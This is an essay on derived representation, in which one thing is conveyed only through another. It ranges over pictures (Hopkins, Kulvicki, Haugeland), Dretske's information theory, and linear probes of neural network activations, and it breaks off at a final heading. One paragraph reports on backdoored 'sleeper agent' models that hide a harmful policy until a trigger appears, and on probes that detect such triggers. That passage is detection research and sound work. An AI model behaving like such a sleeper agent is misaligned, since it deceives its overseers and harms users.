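# Derived representation: when something is represented only through something else

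## What does it mean to represent one thing through another?

Derived representation is representing, or at least conveying, one thing by way of another. For example, a painting may show a seated woman who symbolises Despair. Robert Hopkins, a philosopher who works on pictures, opens *Explaining Depiction* with this case and suggests that the painting does not represent the woman and Despair in the same way. The paint shows a woman, and conveys Despair only through her. A written description of the same woman would also convey Despair through her, although words and paint represent a woman in quite different ways.

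Something similar can happen inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, which learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A language model that represents only how common each word is could seem to represent nouns, because researchers could use the numbers it computes for each word to predict whether that word is a noun. The most common English words are mostly articles, prepositions and pronouns, and rare words are very often nouns, so a word's frequency is enough to guess its part of speech much better than chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, gives this correlation as an example of how such a prediction can succeed without detecting the property that the researchers had in mind.

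### Vehicle, content and information

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as the lines on a map or the firing of a neuron. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as the stretch of country the map shows. The two can have different properties. For example, the word "red" printed in black ink is a black vehicle that represents the color red.

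A representation with content can be right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives a visual experience of a ripe strawberry as red as an accurate example, and a mental image of George Washington with dreadlocks as an inaccurate one. Hopkins's example is a picture of a blue Eiffel Tower, which gets the colour wrong but is still a picture of the Eiffel Tower. Knowing a vehicle's content means knowing what the world would have to be like for the vehicle to be correct.

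Carrying information about something is a weaker relation than representing it. A vehicle carries information about a condition when the vehicle's state changes the probability of that condition, that is, when P(condition | state) differs from P(condition). Wet pavement carries information about rain in this sense. If a street-cleaning lorry wets the pavement on a clear morning, the pavement is poor evidence of rain but does not misrepresent the weather, whereas a fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is wrong.

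A common view is that the gauge has a function, which the pavement lacks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes representations as components inside a system whose function is to encode information about things outside it and so to drive appropriate behaviour. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, an experience of some property is a state of a system that evolved to indicate that property. The gauge gets its function from engineers, and the eye from natural selection. It is less obvious where the parts of a neural network would get theirs, though training is the natural candidate.

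Even a strong correlation is not enough on its own to settle what a state represents. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* considers a neural state that correlates tightly with pictures of the actress Halle Berry. Suppose the same state also occurs when a lookalike appears. The state is in error if it represents Halle Berry, but correct if it represents a certain kind of face. The correlations are the same on both readings, so they can't determine whether the state is in error.

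### Activations and probes

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to produce new numbers. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the network is in use. The activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with the input. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, calls for distinguishing contents stored in the weights from contents of the activations. The rest of this subject is almost entirely about activations.

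In a language model, every word or word fragment has its own list of activations at each layer, often thousands of numbers long. We can treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the numbers, such as twice the first minus the third. An input's position along that direction is a single number that varies between inputs.

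Early work on image classifiers suggested that individual neurons might each represent one visual attribute, such as red or a vertical edge. But many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, as Barez and colleagues recount, so researchers began looking for patterns spread across many neurons, very often directions.

A linear probe is a simple tool for that search. It is a small model, separate from the network, that researchers train to predict a concept from the activations. They collect examples with labels, for instance several thousand words that somebody has marked as noun or not noun, and record the network's activations h₁, h₂, …, h_d for each. The probe computes a weighted sum

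s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and answers "noun" if s comes out above zero. Training the probe means choosing the weights w and the offset b so that its answers match the labels as well as possible. Researchers then try it on words that it has not met before. If it does well, the concept is decodable from the activations at that layer.

The weights w also define a direction in activation space, but it may not be the network's own direction for nouns. A researcher chose the concept and supplied the labels, and training the probe determined the direction. The network's later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

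For some purposes, none of this matters. The survey describes linear probes for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, then follows a hidden harmful policy. The probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99 per cent, where guessing gives 50, although the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. That is enough for an alarm, as long as whatever the probe picks up keeps accompanying the harmful behaviour, but it isn't enough to establish what the model represents.

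### Two meanings of "feature"

Machine-learning researchers' most common word in this area is "feature", which they use for both vehicles and contents. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In an influential 2020 paper on image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network. The same paper describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", meaning features of the dog. A 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues instead uses the word mostly for things that a neuron responds to, like the colour red, and occasionally for directions in activation space.

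Later writers still use "feature" in different senses. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) treats a feature as a property of the input that the activations encode. For example, a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" from the word "dog". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) uses the same sense. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) instead places features inside the network, and lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things people call features.

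The distinction matters because the two senses can lead to different conclusions. The claim that a model "has a feature for truth" may mean that truth is a property of sentences that we can recover from the model's activations, or that the model contains a direction whose content is truth. A successful probe is decent evidence for the first but, by itself, rather weak evidence for the second. A writer who uses the same word for both can switch between them without noticing.

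From here on, "feature" means only the vehicle, a unit or a direction in a network's activations, and "concept" means what the feature is about. Barez and colleagues also use "feature" for something inside the network, but they require its activation to be predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it. That requirement is reasonable, but it makes the definition depend on the result of an experiment. Researchers need a name for a direction while they are testing it, even if changing it turns out to do nothing. Williams and colleagues note that machine-learning papers sometimes call any pattern of activations a "representation". The narrower sense, in which a representation has content that can be right or wrong, is the useful one for the questions that follow.

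A commenter on Williams's post doubted that anyone could still break the habit of using "feature" both ways, and thought it was harder to keep straight the difference between features that researchers find from local statistics and features that they find from their effect on the whole computation. The commenter has a point, because a probe works from statistics and so doesn't show what the network does with what the probe finds.

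### Three links between one content and another

"Derived representation" seems to have no settled meaning that covers both the painting and the network. Philosophers of mind use the phrase for something else. Mendelovici's *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions* applies it to non-fundamental representational features of the mind that arise because we ascribe contents to ourselves, and her *Singular Experiences (With and Without Objects)* (2021) draws on the same view. In the sense needed for pictures and networks, a vehicle gives a derived representation of B when it represents or conveys B only by way of A, where A is something that the vehicle represents, alone or together with other vehicles. A is the intermediate content.

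The definition does not specify how A is connected to B. At least three different kinds of connection fit it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A may itself stand for B, as the seated woman stands for Despair. This connection rests on convention, or on what the painter intended and viewers can recognise. It does not require a statistical link between sitting and despair, and presumably there is none. A viewer who does not know the symbol will see the woman but will not recognise her as Despair.

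A may instead correlate with B. The needle of a fuel gauge represents the level of fuel, and because a fuller tank usually takes a car further, the needle also carries information about how far the car can still go, whether or not anyone interprets it. But that information is only as reliable as the correlation. If the car is towing a heavy trailer, the needle still shows the fuel level correctly, but a driver who expects the usual distance will run out early. Similarly, the probe that identifies nouns by word frequency will probably label "betwixt", a rare preposition, as a noun, even though the network represents the word's frequency correctly.

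The remaining possibility is that B can be computed from several represented things at once. Imagine a network with one feature for being an animal and another for living in people's houses, each at 1 or 0, and no feature for being a pet. A linear probe can add the two and subtract 1.5. A tiger and a sofa each score −0.5, while a cat scores 0.5 and is classified as a pet. The probe will do very well, though it will misclassify house spiders as pets. Its success depends little on accidents of its training text, because being a pet is mostly a matter of being an animal and living in a house. If later layers of the network add the two features and act on the sum, there is a fair case that the network represents pets from that point on. If only the probe adds them, the concept comes from the probe. Barez and colleagues make much the same distinction between a property that is "computable from"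 the activations and one that is "encoded in" them.

An actual probe need not fit only one of these categories. A probe for nouns could compute its answer from a weighted combination of the word's frequency, its ending and whether "the" came just before it. Each of these correlates with being a noun but does not define it.

### The difference from derived intentionality

Derived representation in this sense is different from derived intentionality, an older and better-known idea. Intentionality is the philosophers' word for aboutness. Words, maps and road signs are about things only because people use and understand them that way. Philosophers, notably John Searle, call this derived intentionality and contrast it with the original intentionality of minds, which doesn't depend on anyone interpreting them. Mendelovici's use of "derived representation" is closer to this idea than to the kind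 of representation in the painting of Despair.

Derived intentionality concerns where a vehicle gets its meaning, while derived representation concerns the route from the vehicle to what it conveys. The word "dog" gets its meaning entirely from English speakers, but it means dogs directly, with no intermediate content. A rabbit's perception of a moving shadow doesn't depend on any interpreter for its meaning, but it may convey the presence of a hawk only through the shadow. The painting has both properties, which may be one reason the two ideas are easy to confuse.

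One can therefore ask whether a given feature is about nouns or about common words without settling whether neural networks have any intentionality of their own. Perhaps their activations are about something only because people built the networks, trained them on human writing and read their output. A fuel gauge also has only the meaning that its makers and users give it, but it still represents fuel rather than distance.

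## How can a picture represent what it does not depict?

Philosophers use "depiction" for the way of representing that is special to pictures. In this sense, the painting in *Explaining Depiction* depicts the seated woman but not Despair. It represents Despair in the same way as a written description of the woman would. Once someone understands that the painting or the description represents the woman, they only need to know that she symbolises Despair. Hopkins says only that this is "tempting to say", but he draws a fairly strong conclusion from it. If words can represent Despair in the same way as the painting, that way of representing is not special to pictures.

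Much older art represents things it does not depict. God and Justice have no shape or colour for a painter to copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) notes that pictures represent God by depicting a bearded man, and Justice by depicting a blindfolded woman carrying scales.

### Two marks of derived content

Hopkins's comparison suggests two ways to recognise derived content. First, the content remains when the vehicle changes, as long as the new vehicle still represents the intermediate content and the link between the two contents holds. Second, the content disappears when the intermediate content is removed.

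We can test for survival in the example by replacing the oil painting with a bronze, a charcoal drawing or a paragraph of prose. Each still conveys Despair if it keeps whatever makes the woman the symbol, perhaps a bowed head. Hopkins's painting also expresses melancholy, which may well not survive the change. If the melancholy comes from muddy colours and heavy brushwork, a brisk police description of the same woman would lose it.

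A prose version of the picture still represents the woman too, so carrying over from paint to prose isn't enough to show that a content is derived. The writer has to find words for the woman, and English has to connect those words with women, but nobody has to set up a further connection between the words and Despair.

If someone paints out the woman and leaves the chair and the wall, the painting no longer conveys Despair, unless it does so in another way, such as through a caption or a second symbol in the corner. Painting her out also destroys some of the original paint, but that isn't why Despair is lost, because it comes back if somebody puts her back in pastel. Showing the woman doesn't depend on conveying Despair. In a society where seated women stood for Patience, the same canvas would still show her but would not convey Despair.

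The link between the contents need not be symbolic. Hopkins imagines a picture that indicates a lion by its footprints alone. Someone in the scene would see that a lion was present without seeing the lion. Likewise, he thinks, the picture depicts a scene with a lion in it but does not depict the lion. He also considers a diagram of a magnetic field, which on one analysis depicts how iron filings would settle on a sheet of paper and represents the field only non-pictorially, if at all. The footprint example has both marks of derived representation, since a written description of the footprints would indicate the lion just as well, and a drawing of smooth sand would not indicate it.

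Some of what a picture represents without depicting it is not derived. A drawing of St Anne by Leonardo, for example, merely shows a woman from the front, and Leonardo had no idea what Anne looked like. *Explaining Depiction* treats the drawing as depicting a woman with certain properties and representing Anne in some non-pictorial way. Anne would not be preserved in a change of vehicle. A sculptor who copied the woman exactly, without knowing the drawing's title, would have made a statue of some woman or other. Leonardo's intention and the title connect the drawing with Anne, and copying the woman's appearance reproduces neither. A saint with a recognised attribute, like St Catherine with her wheel, is different, because any vehicle that represents the wheel can represent the saint through it.

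John Hyman, another philosopher of depiction, draws a similar distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, a picture's reference is whom or what it portrays, and its sense is how it presents that person or thing. Kramskoy painted Tolstoy in 1873 as dark-haired and seated, and Repin painted him in 1901 as grey-haired and standing. The two portraits have the same reference but different senses. Hyman thinks the shapes and colours on the canvas determine the sense, while the artist's intention normally determines the reference.

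### Bare-bones and fleshed-out content

A painting of a seated woman is a flat surface covered in patches of colour that are based on her. On some accounts, it represents her only through something more basic.

The philosopher John Haugeland held a strong version of this view. The Brains Blog's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* quotes his discussion of a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background. It is natural to think that the silhouette has the same content as the sentence "the Earth is round". Haugeland denied it. The sentence picks out an object and attributes a property to it, whereas the silhouette does neither, and represents only a pattern of light and dark from some perspective. The sentence could also be true if the Earth were transparent, or just as bright as the background, and the silhouette rules both out. (Fred Dretske also compared pictures with statements,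 in his theory of information.)

Haugeland called the pattern of light and dark the silhouette's skeletal content. A more common name now is bare-bones content, in contrast to the fleshed-out content that viewers supply. A viewer who knows enough about the world can tell that such a pattern would normally come only from a round object, and fill in the object and its roundness.

*Design & Syntax in Pictures* (Hopkins 2023) sets out, and then criticises, John Kulvicki's more exact account of bare-bones content for colour photographs. On this account, each place on the photograph's surface represents a place in a flat array, according to the rules of linear perspective. The colour at that place represents the colour of the light that reaches the eye from there. This differs from the colour of a surface, since a pink wall in white light and a white wall in pink light send the eye light of the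 same colour. The bare-bones content of a photograph of a beach at sunset is therefore a two-dimensional array of colours, without sand, sea or depth. The photograph depicts the beach partly because it represents the array that the beach itself would present from the right position.

If Kulvicki is right, the beach and the seated woman each have both marks of derived content. A print and a screen that present the same array will both show the woman, and scrambling the array will make her disappear. Despair is then two steps from the array instead of one. So whether a content is derived depends on the level we start from, and calling it derived doesn't settle whether the picture depicts it.

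Hopkins's own theory allows for this. *Explaining Depiction* uses a traced pyramid to explain how a flat picture can look like a solid object. If you trace the outline of a pyramid on a misty window, each part of the tracing takes up the same angle at your eye as the matching part of the pyramid. As a whole, the tracing and the pyramid take up the same solid angle, which Hopkins calls their outline shape. On his view, to see a horse in a picture is to see part of the surface as resembling a horse in outline shape. Pictures can also depict a horse as saddled or as having a long mane, which Hopkins explains by saying that these properties correlate with outline shape. So he accepts that some of what a picture depicts depends on correlation, and he cannot treat all content that depends on a correlation as merely inferred.

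But he does not accept that bare-bones content underlies everything else. His objection uses a well-known illusion by the vision scientist Edward Adelson, a picture of a checkerboard partly in shadow. Two of the squares are the same grey on the page. On Kulvicki's account, extended to black-and-white pictures, equal greys represent equal amounts of light reaching the eye, so the picture represents the squares as matching in that respect. Viewers instead see a darker square in the light and a paler one in the shadow, and are shocked to learn that the greys match. If pictures depict what viewers can see in them, it is doubtful that this one depicts the match, and so doubtful that marks determine content in the regular way Kulvicki needs.

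A defender of bare-bones content might reply that viewers need not be conscious of it. Hopkins himself accepts that the visual system must respond to the amount of light reaching the eye, because it uses this to work out how dark surfaces are and how brightly they are lit. This seems right, but it shows only that responding to the array of light is a stage in seeing, which is a weaker claim than that the picture depicts the array.

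Haugeland also warned against confusing representing with recording. Suppose somebody photographs a page on which a writer has described the seated woman. A reader can recover the description from the photograph, and through it the woman and Despair. But in Haugeland's view the photograph only records the description and does not share its content. A photograph of a photograph is different, because an accurate picture of a picture, made in the same system, has the same bare-bones content as the original, according to a review of Kulvicki's book *Images* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. So when a clever enough person can still recover a content after a change of vehicle, the new vehicle may only convey that content rather than represent it, as the photograph of the page conveys Despair to anyone who can read.

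### Artefact, artwork and subject

Kulvicki's basic level concerns the scene in a picture. Dilworth (2005) proposes a different intermediate content in *The Double Content of Art*. He argues that a physical canvas represents an artwork, which in turn represents a subject.

The idea is easiest to accept for plays. Shakespeare's manuscript, the printed copies and every performance are different physical things or events, but in Dilworth's view each represents the play *Hamlet*. The play represents the prince and his troubles. The prince has the mark of survival, because he is present in both manuscript and performance as long as both represent the play. Dilworth extends the account to novels, films and paintings. In *Depictive Seeing and Double Content* (Dilworth 2010), the version for pictures starts from the fact that a viewer can literally see only the picture's design. The design encodes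 content about itself, and this design content in turn encodes the subject.

The main alternative is that *Hamlet* is a type and its copies and performances are instances of it, much as every printed A is an instance of one letter. Representation would then have only one stage, from the copy to the prince. Dilworth argues against this with cases where one physical object corresponds to more than one work. A printmaker could create different artworks by changing which way up her prints hang, and two sculptures could have the same design. If two works can share a design, neither can be identical with it.

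These cases are decent evidence that a work is more than a design, but they don't show that the canvas *represents* the work. The argument is better for plays. A representation with content ought to be capable of error, and a performance can get the play wrong, for example when an actor forgets a speech. It is harder to say how an undamaged canvas could get its own artwork wrong, so Dilworth's first stage looks less secure for paintings than for plays. The Despair example doesn't need that stage, since the representation of Despair depends on the woman whether or not an artwork comes between her and the canvas.

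### A sitter's mood

Symbols and footprints are fairly easy cases, and easier than a sad face, because most people agree that in them a viewer sees one thing and works out another.

Hopkins holds that pictures can depict only what people can see. Portraits are a possible counterexample, since painters often want to show a sitter's character. He replies that portraits depict only the aspects of character that are visible, in the curl of the lips or the furrowing of the brows, and can't depict a trait that the sitter conceals completely. On this view a portrait can depict someone as sad, while on the rival view it depicts the mouth and brow, and the viewer infers the sadness.

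The sadness in the portrait has both marks of derived content. Many readers could tell from a careful description of the mouth and brow that the woman is sad, and the sadness disappears if a restorer smooths those features out. But we would expect the same if the portrait depicts the sadness, since a drooping mouth and a knotted brow are how sadness looks. The marks establish that the sadness depends on the features, but not whether the viewer sees it or infers it.

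According to Hopkins in *Explaining Depiction*, a viewer needs only a general ability with pictures and knowledge of how a thing looks to understand that a picture depicts it. Someone who knows how sad people look can see the sadness in a drooping face. But if a picture shows a woman with a composed face holding a black-edged letter, the viewer can gather that she is in mourning only by knowing what black edges on a letter used to mean. The picture conveys her grief through the letter without depicting it.

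Another test is whether the property is given to the viewer immediately. Voltolini (2026), in *The necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for a higher level property to be perceivable*, makes this a condition of perceiving "higher-level" properties, roughly those beyond simple colours and shapes. He also points out that people can both see and think that somebody has a white face, so naming a property does not settle whether a person perceives it. Sadness in a drooping face seems to meet the condition of immediacy. If immediacy meant only speed, however, the test would count too many properties as perceived, because a regular visitor to galleries may recognise Justice as fast as she notices the blindfold. Voltolini pairs immediacy with a further condition.

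Hopkins's test also has a problem, because knowing how something looks is not always clear-cut, even for shapes. One of Gabriel Greenberg's puzzles on the blog Aesthetics for Birds (2013) concerns two line drawings of a cube. The artist draws one from off a corner, and it naturally counts as depicting something cube-shaped. The other, drawn from directly overhead, is just a square. If the square depicts a cube, it is hard to see why it doesn't equally depict a long box seen end-on, or a flat tile. Probably it depicts a square face, and anyone who knows the artist was drawing a cube infers the rest. Yet a photograph of a house taken squarely from the front may show a single wall, and few people would say that it depicts only the wall and that they infer the house. People seem more willing to say that a picture of one side depicts the whole object when the object is a familiar one like a house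 than when it is a cube.

### Properties of properties

A crimson cloak has a colour, and that colour has its own properties, such as being dark and being closer to orange than to green. A painting can depict the cloak as crimson, but it is less obvious that it can depict the crimson as dark. In *Depicting Properties' Properties*, Kulvicki (2021) argues that pictures do depict properties of properties, a possibility he says philosophers have discussed very little.

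The argument has to meet Hopkins's requirement that people can see whatever a picture depicts. Kulvicki suggests that it can, because recent work on perception gives reason to believe people perceive properties of properties. He also connects pictures with diagrams and maps, which philosophers usually take to represent such properties. On a graph of temperature, for example, the steepness of the line represents how fast the temperature is changing, which is a property of the temperature. If pictures also represent properties of properties, depiction is closer to what diagrams do than earlier accounts allowed.

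The comparison with diagrams is weaker support than the point about perception. *Explaining Depiction* describes a graph of the temperature of a colourless gas, in which the line's height, thickness and hue together represent the temperature. The graph represents a great deal without depicting anything, because the gas has no visual appearance and the graph does not show it from any point of view. So although a diagram can represent a property of a property, it doesn't follow that a picture can depict one.

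Kulvicki points out that if he is right, theories that explain depiction by resemblance have to change. Such theories usually compare a property of the surface with a property of the object, such as their outline shapes. To cover properties of properties, they would presumably have to compare relations as well. For example, the paint of the cloak might be darker than the paint of a sleeve, just as the cloak's colour is darker than the sleeve's, even though neither paint matches the colour it stands for.

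The rival view is that the painting depicts only the two colours and the viewer compares them. Somebody who reads that a cloak is crimson and its sleeve pale pink can work out that the cloak is darker without being told. On this view, a viewer does the same with the painting, only faster. The view is simple, because the two colours already determine which is darker and the painting need not depict that separately.

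An ink sketch makes the rival view less convincing. Suppose the artist shades the cloak with close hatching and the sleeve with a few open lines. Viewers will see that the cloak is darker than the sleeve, although the sketch doesn't specify the colour or exact darkness of either. The sketch still represents the relation without the colours that were supposed to be the intermediate content, so the relation lacks the mark of removal. Someone who favours inference could say that the sketch depicts two rough shades and that viewers compare those. That is possible, but the shades are now so indefinite that "darker than the sleeve" may be the most definite thing the sketch conveys about the cloak's colour.

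The two sides also need to draw the line between seeing and inferring in different places. Viewers see the comparison of shades in the picture by Hopkins's test, because they only need to know how darker and lighter things look. Someone who wants to count the comparison as inferred needs a stricter standard. Haugeland's is stricter, since he left to the viewer everything that requires background familiarity with the world, but it would also exclude the cloak and the woman wearing it. A standard that excluded only the darkness of the cloak's colour, and kept the cloak and the colour itself, would need a separate defence.

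Kulvicki's conclusion is plausible for properties like these, which can be seen by looking at a colour, but not for every property a colour has. For example, purple was the colour of Roman emperors, but nobody could discover that by looking at a purple cloak. A viewer who knows this may still learn from a portrait of a man in purple that he is an emperor, but they learn it through the colour.

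## What does a signal carry only by carrying something else?

Someone who hears a doorbell learns that the bell is ringing, and usually that somebody has pressed the button. The ringing is linked to the press by wiring, not by a convention like the one that linked purple with Roman emperors, so the sound would be evidence of a press even if nobody had ever noticed the connection.

Fred Dretske used the doorbell example in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), where he tried to explain perception, knowledge and belief in terms of information. His theory covers derived representation where a correlation connects the intermediate content with the derived content.

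### Information and certainty

Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information a source produces and how much of it reaches a receiver. A throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely possibilities to one, so it produces log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. But the theory deals mostly in averages and doesn't specify what any particular signal is about. Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) gives the example of two messages, one that his grandmother had a stroke and one that his daughter is getting married. We can average how much information they carry, but not what they are about.

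He therefore defined the content of a single signal. Let r be the signal, s the thing it concerns, F some condition of that thing, and k whatever the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

A signal carries the information that s is F only if it makes it certain that s is F and the receiver was not already certain. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol, given the gauge's reading, is 1.

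This is much stricter than carrying information *about* something. Wet pavement carries information about rain, but it does not carry the information *that* it rained if a street-cleaning lorry could have wetted it.

The probability must also rest on a law or a regular dependence. Dretske imagines a thermometer that reads 72°F in his room while another person's room happens to be at 72°F too. The reading carries the information that his room is at 72°F, but not that the other room is, because it depends only on the temperature of his room.

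What a signal carries can also depend on what the receiver knows. If a player knows that a chess knight must be on one of two squares, a signal that it is not on the first also carries the information that it is on the second. For a player who doesn't know this, the same signal carries only the information that the knight is not on the first square.

### The xerox principle

Under Dretske's xerox principle, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. The name comes from photocopying, since a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. In the doorbell case, the sound carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, so the sound carries that information too. Dretske describes the information about the button as nested in the information about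 the bell.

The principle follows from his definition. If ringing makes a press certain, then ringing without a press has probability 0. The sound makes ringing certain, so hearing the sound without a press also has probability 0. This holds however else the sound and the press might be related.

Nesting differs from derived representation because it includes cases where one condition is part of another. For example, a signal that carries the information that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, because being a rectangle is part of being square rather than a separate condition that correlates with it.

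Nesting can also run in both directions. *Information and Information Processing* (Chater, 1989), a thesis on Dretske's theory, describes an observer who shouts "Hurrah!" whenever a coin lands heads and "Oh no!" whenever it lands tails. The coin determines the shout, but anyone who hears the shout can work out how the coin fell. If a doorbell is equally reliable, so that every press rings the bell and nothing else does, the ringing is nested in the press just as the press is nested in the ringing. Something other than nesting must then explain why we say that the sound carries the press through the ringing.

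### Analog and digital information

People normally call a representation analog if it varies continuously, like the pointer of a speedometer, and digital if it has separate states, like a warning light. Dretske uses the words differently in *Sensation and Perception* (1981), an excerpt from his book. There, a signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no further information about s, apart from what is nested in s's being F. If it carries something more specific about s, it carries the information that s is F in analog form.

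Suppose a cup has coffee in it. Someone who says "The cup has coffee in it" conveys that fact in digital form, because the sentence leaves open how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like. A photograph conveys the same fact in analog form, because it also shows roughly how full the cup is and the cup's shape, size and colour. The photograph carries its most specific information in digital form, but putting that information into words would take an enormously complicated sentence.

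Dretske's main example is a machine that helps a novice driver change gear. A speedometer registers the car's speed as a whole number from 0 to 99 miles per hour. If all 100 speeds are equally likely, the reading carries log₂ 100 bits, which he gives as 6.65. The speedometer drives a converter that plays one of four tones, the lowest for speeds from 0 to 14, the next for 15 to 24, the third for 25 to 49 and the highest for 50 to 99. At 43 miles per hour the driver hears the third tone, which narrows the 100 possible speeds to 25 and so carries log₂(100/25), or 2 bits.

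The second tone covers only ten speeds and carries the most information, about 3.32 bits, while the highest tone covers fifty and carries 1 bit. The average, weighted by how often each tone sounds, is about 1.74 bits, roughly a quarter of what the speedometer supplies. For Dretske, this loss makes the machine a simple classifier. It treats 32 and 43 miles per hour as the same, and a system that kept every difference would not have sorted anything into kinds.

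He thought that perception supplies information in analog form, and that recognising something means extracting one piece of it and discarding the rest. He cited experiments in which people saw nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds but could name only three or four. A marker shown 150 milliseconds after the letters disappeared could still change which ones they named, so their visual systems must have held more letters than they could report.

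An animal may be unable to use some of the information in its experience. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver trained monkeys to respond to the larger of two rectangles, and they continued to do so when the sizes changed. Chimpanzees can learn to pick the middle-sized rectangle of three, but monkeys find this extremely difficult. Dretske supposes, for the sake of argument, that they can't learn it at all. If a monkey sees that A is larger than B and B is larger than C, its experience contains the information that B is the middle-sized one, even though nothing the monkey does can depend on it. Someone who recorded the monkey's visual state could presumably still decode that information from the recording.

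A speedometer reading 43 carries the information that the speed is between 25 and 49 only by carrying the more specific information that the speed is 43. That connection holds however the car is wired, because 43 is always between 25 and 49. The connection between a bell and its button, by contrast, can fail, and Dretske used this fact to explain what we hear.

### Why we hear the bell and not the button

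When a visitor presses a doorbell button, the press causes the listener's experience just as much as the ringing does, but we say that the listener hears the bell, not the button. Causation alone cannot explain this. Bogdan (1986), in *The Objects of Perception*, argues that a purely causal account of seeing a table would also count the table's surface and its molecules as things seen, since they too help produce the experience.

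Dretske distinguishes primary from secondary representation. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a post on the Brains Blog, quotes his argument at length and outlines the definition. When a button rings a bell, an experience represents the bell primarily and the button secondarily if it carries information about the button only because of the informational link between button and bell, but does not need that link to carry information about the bell. Dretske uses "represents" here to mean "carries information about", so primary representation in this sense does not yet have content that could be wrong.

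He applies the definition by supposing that the wires short-circuit, so that the bell sometimes rings with nobody at the door. The listener's experience still carries the information that the bell is ringing, but no longer that somebody is pressing the button. The information about the button therefore depends on the information about the bell, and not the reverse, even if, while the wiring worked, the bell rang when and only when somebody pressed the button. In the painting, the representation of Despair depends on the representation of the seated woman in the same way.

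Dretske adds a rusty button that squeaks loudly whenever somebody presses it. A listener may then hear the press itself, even if the button is disconnected from the bell. So a content that reaches someone through an intermediate on one occasion can reach them directly on another. Before we call a content derived, we need to know whether it can reach the vehicle another way.

The test has an awkward consequence when applied to the eardrum. The experience carries information about the bell only because the bell makes the eardrum vibrate. A good recording could produce the same vibration without a bell, which would break the link between bell and eardrum but leave the link between eardrum and experience intact. By Dretske's definition, the experience then seems to give primary representation to the eardrum and only secondary representation to the bell, even though people hear bells, not eardrums.

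Dretske saw the problem and had two replies. The first relies on perceptual constancy. A plate looks much the same size and shape as we walk around it, although its image on the retina keeps changing. An experience that stays the same through those changes carries information about the plate, but not the information that any particular retinal pattern occurred.

In the comments on the Brains Blog post, the philosopher Dan Ryder objects that the experience still carries the information that one of a long list of retinal patterns occurred. It is at least as reliable a sign of "this pattern or that one or that one" as it is of the plate. Dretske also can't simply rule out contents with an "or" in them, because some ordinary concepts seem to have them. Jade, for example, is either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite.

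The second reply is that a belief does not reveal how it came about. Someone who believes that Elmer is dead may have read it in a newspaper or seen him die, and the belief is the same in either case. In a voltmeter, by contrast, voltage can move the pointer only through a current and a magnetic field, so the pointer's position carries information about those as well. The post favors this reply over the one from constancy, but admits that a long list of possible causes raises the same difficulty for it.

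Ryder's objection seems right, but it leaves the order of bell and button untouched. The listener's experience carries information about the button through the bell, whether or not it also carries information about the bell through the eardrum. Primary representation is a comparison between two conditions, and the definition gives no reason to stop at the one we would ordinarily say we hear. (Nicholas Shea's rival criterion looks for the correlation that explains how a system succeeds at its task.)

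### Links that are only probable

Real doorbells sometimes ring by themselves, and people sometimes mistake a telephone for the bell. Suppose that carrying information required a probability of only 0.9. If the sound makes ringing 0.91 probable, and ringing makes a press 0.91 probable, each step meets that threshold. Dretske points out that the probability of a press, given the sound, could still be less than 0.9, in which case the sound would not carry the information that someone pressed the button.

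How far the probability falls depends on a condition called screening off. The ringing screens off the button from the sound if, once we know whether the bell is ringing, the sound gives no further information about the button. In that case,

P(press | sound) = 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × P(press | no ringing).

The first term is about 0.83. If nobody presses the button when the bell is silent, the second term is 0 and the probability is also about 0.83. If people press it in half of those cases, the probability rises to about 0.87. In longer chains where each condition screens off what lies beyond it, the probability can fall to 0.62 with five such links and below one half with eight.

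Without screening off, the probability at the end of the chain can fall below 0.83. Suppose that 91 of every 100 rings come from the button, and the other nine from damp in the wires, which also makes the bell crackle. A crackling ring makes it certain that the bell is ringing, and ringing in general makes a press 91 per cent likely, but the probability of a press given a crackling ring is 0. A clear ring is better evidence of a press than ringing in general, so a listener who can hear the difference learns more about the button than they could from the ringing alone.

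The xerox principle therefore needs probability 1, or at least some assurance about screening off and the number of links. The distinction between primary and secondary representation can hold at probabilities below 1. If an electrician rewires the bell to ring at random, the sound still makes it 0.91 probable that the bell is ringing, but it no longer carries information about the button, so the probability of a press returns to what it was before the listener heard the sound.

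### Is probability 1 too much to ask?

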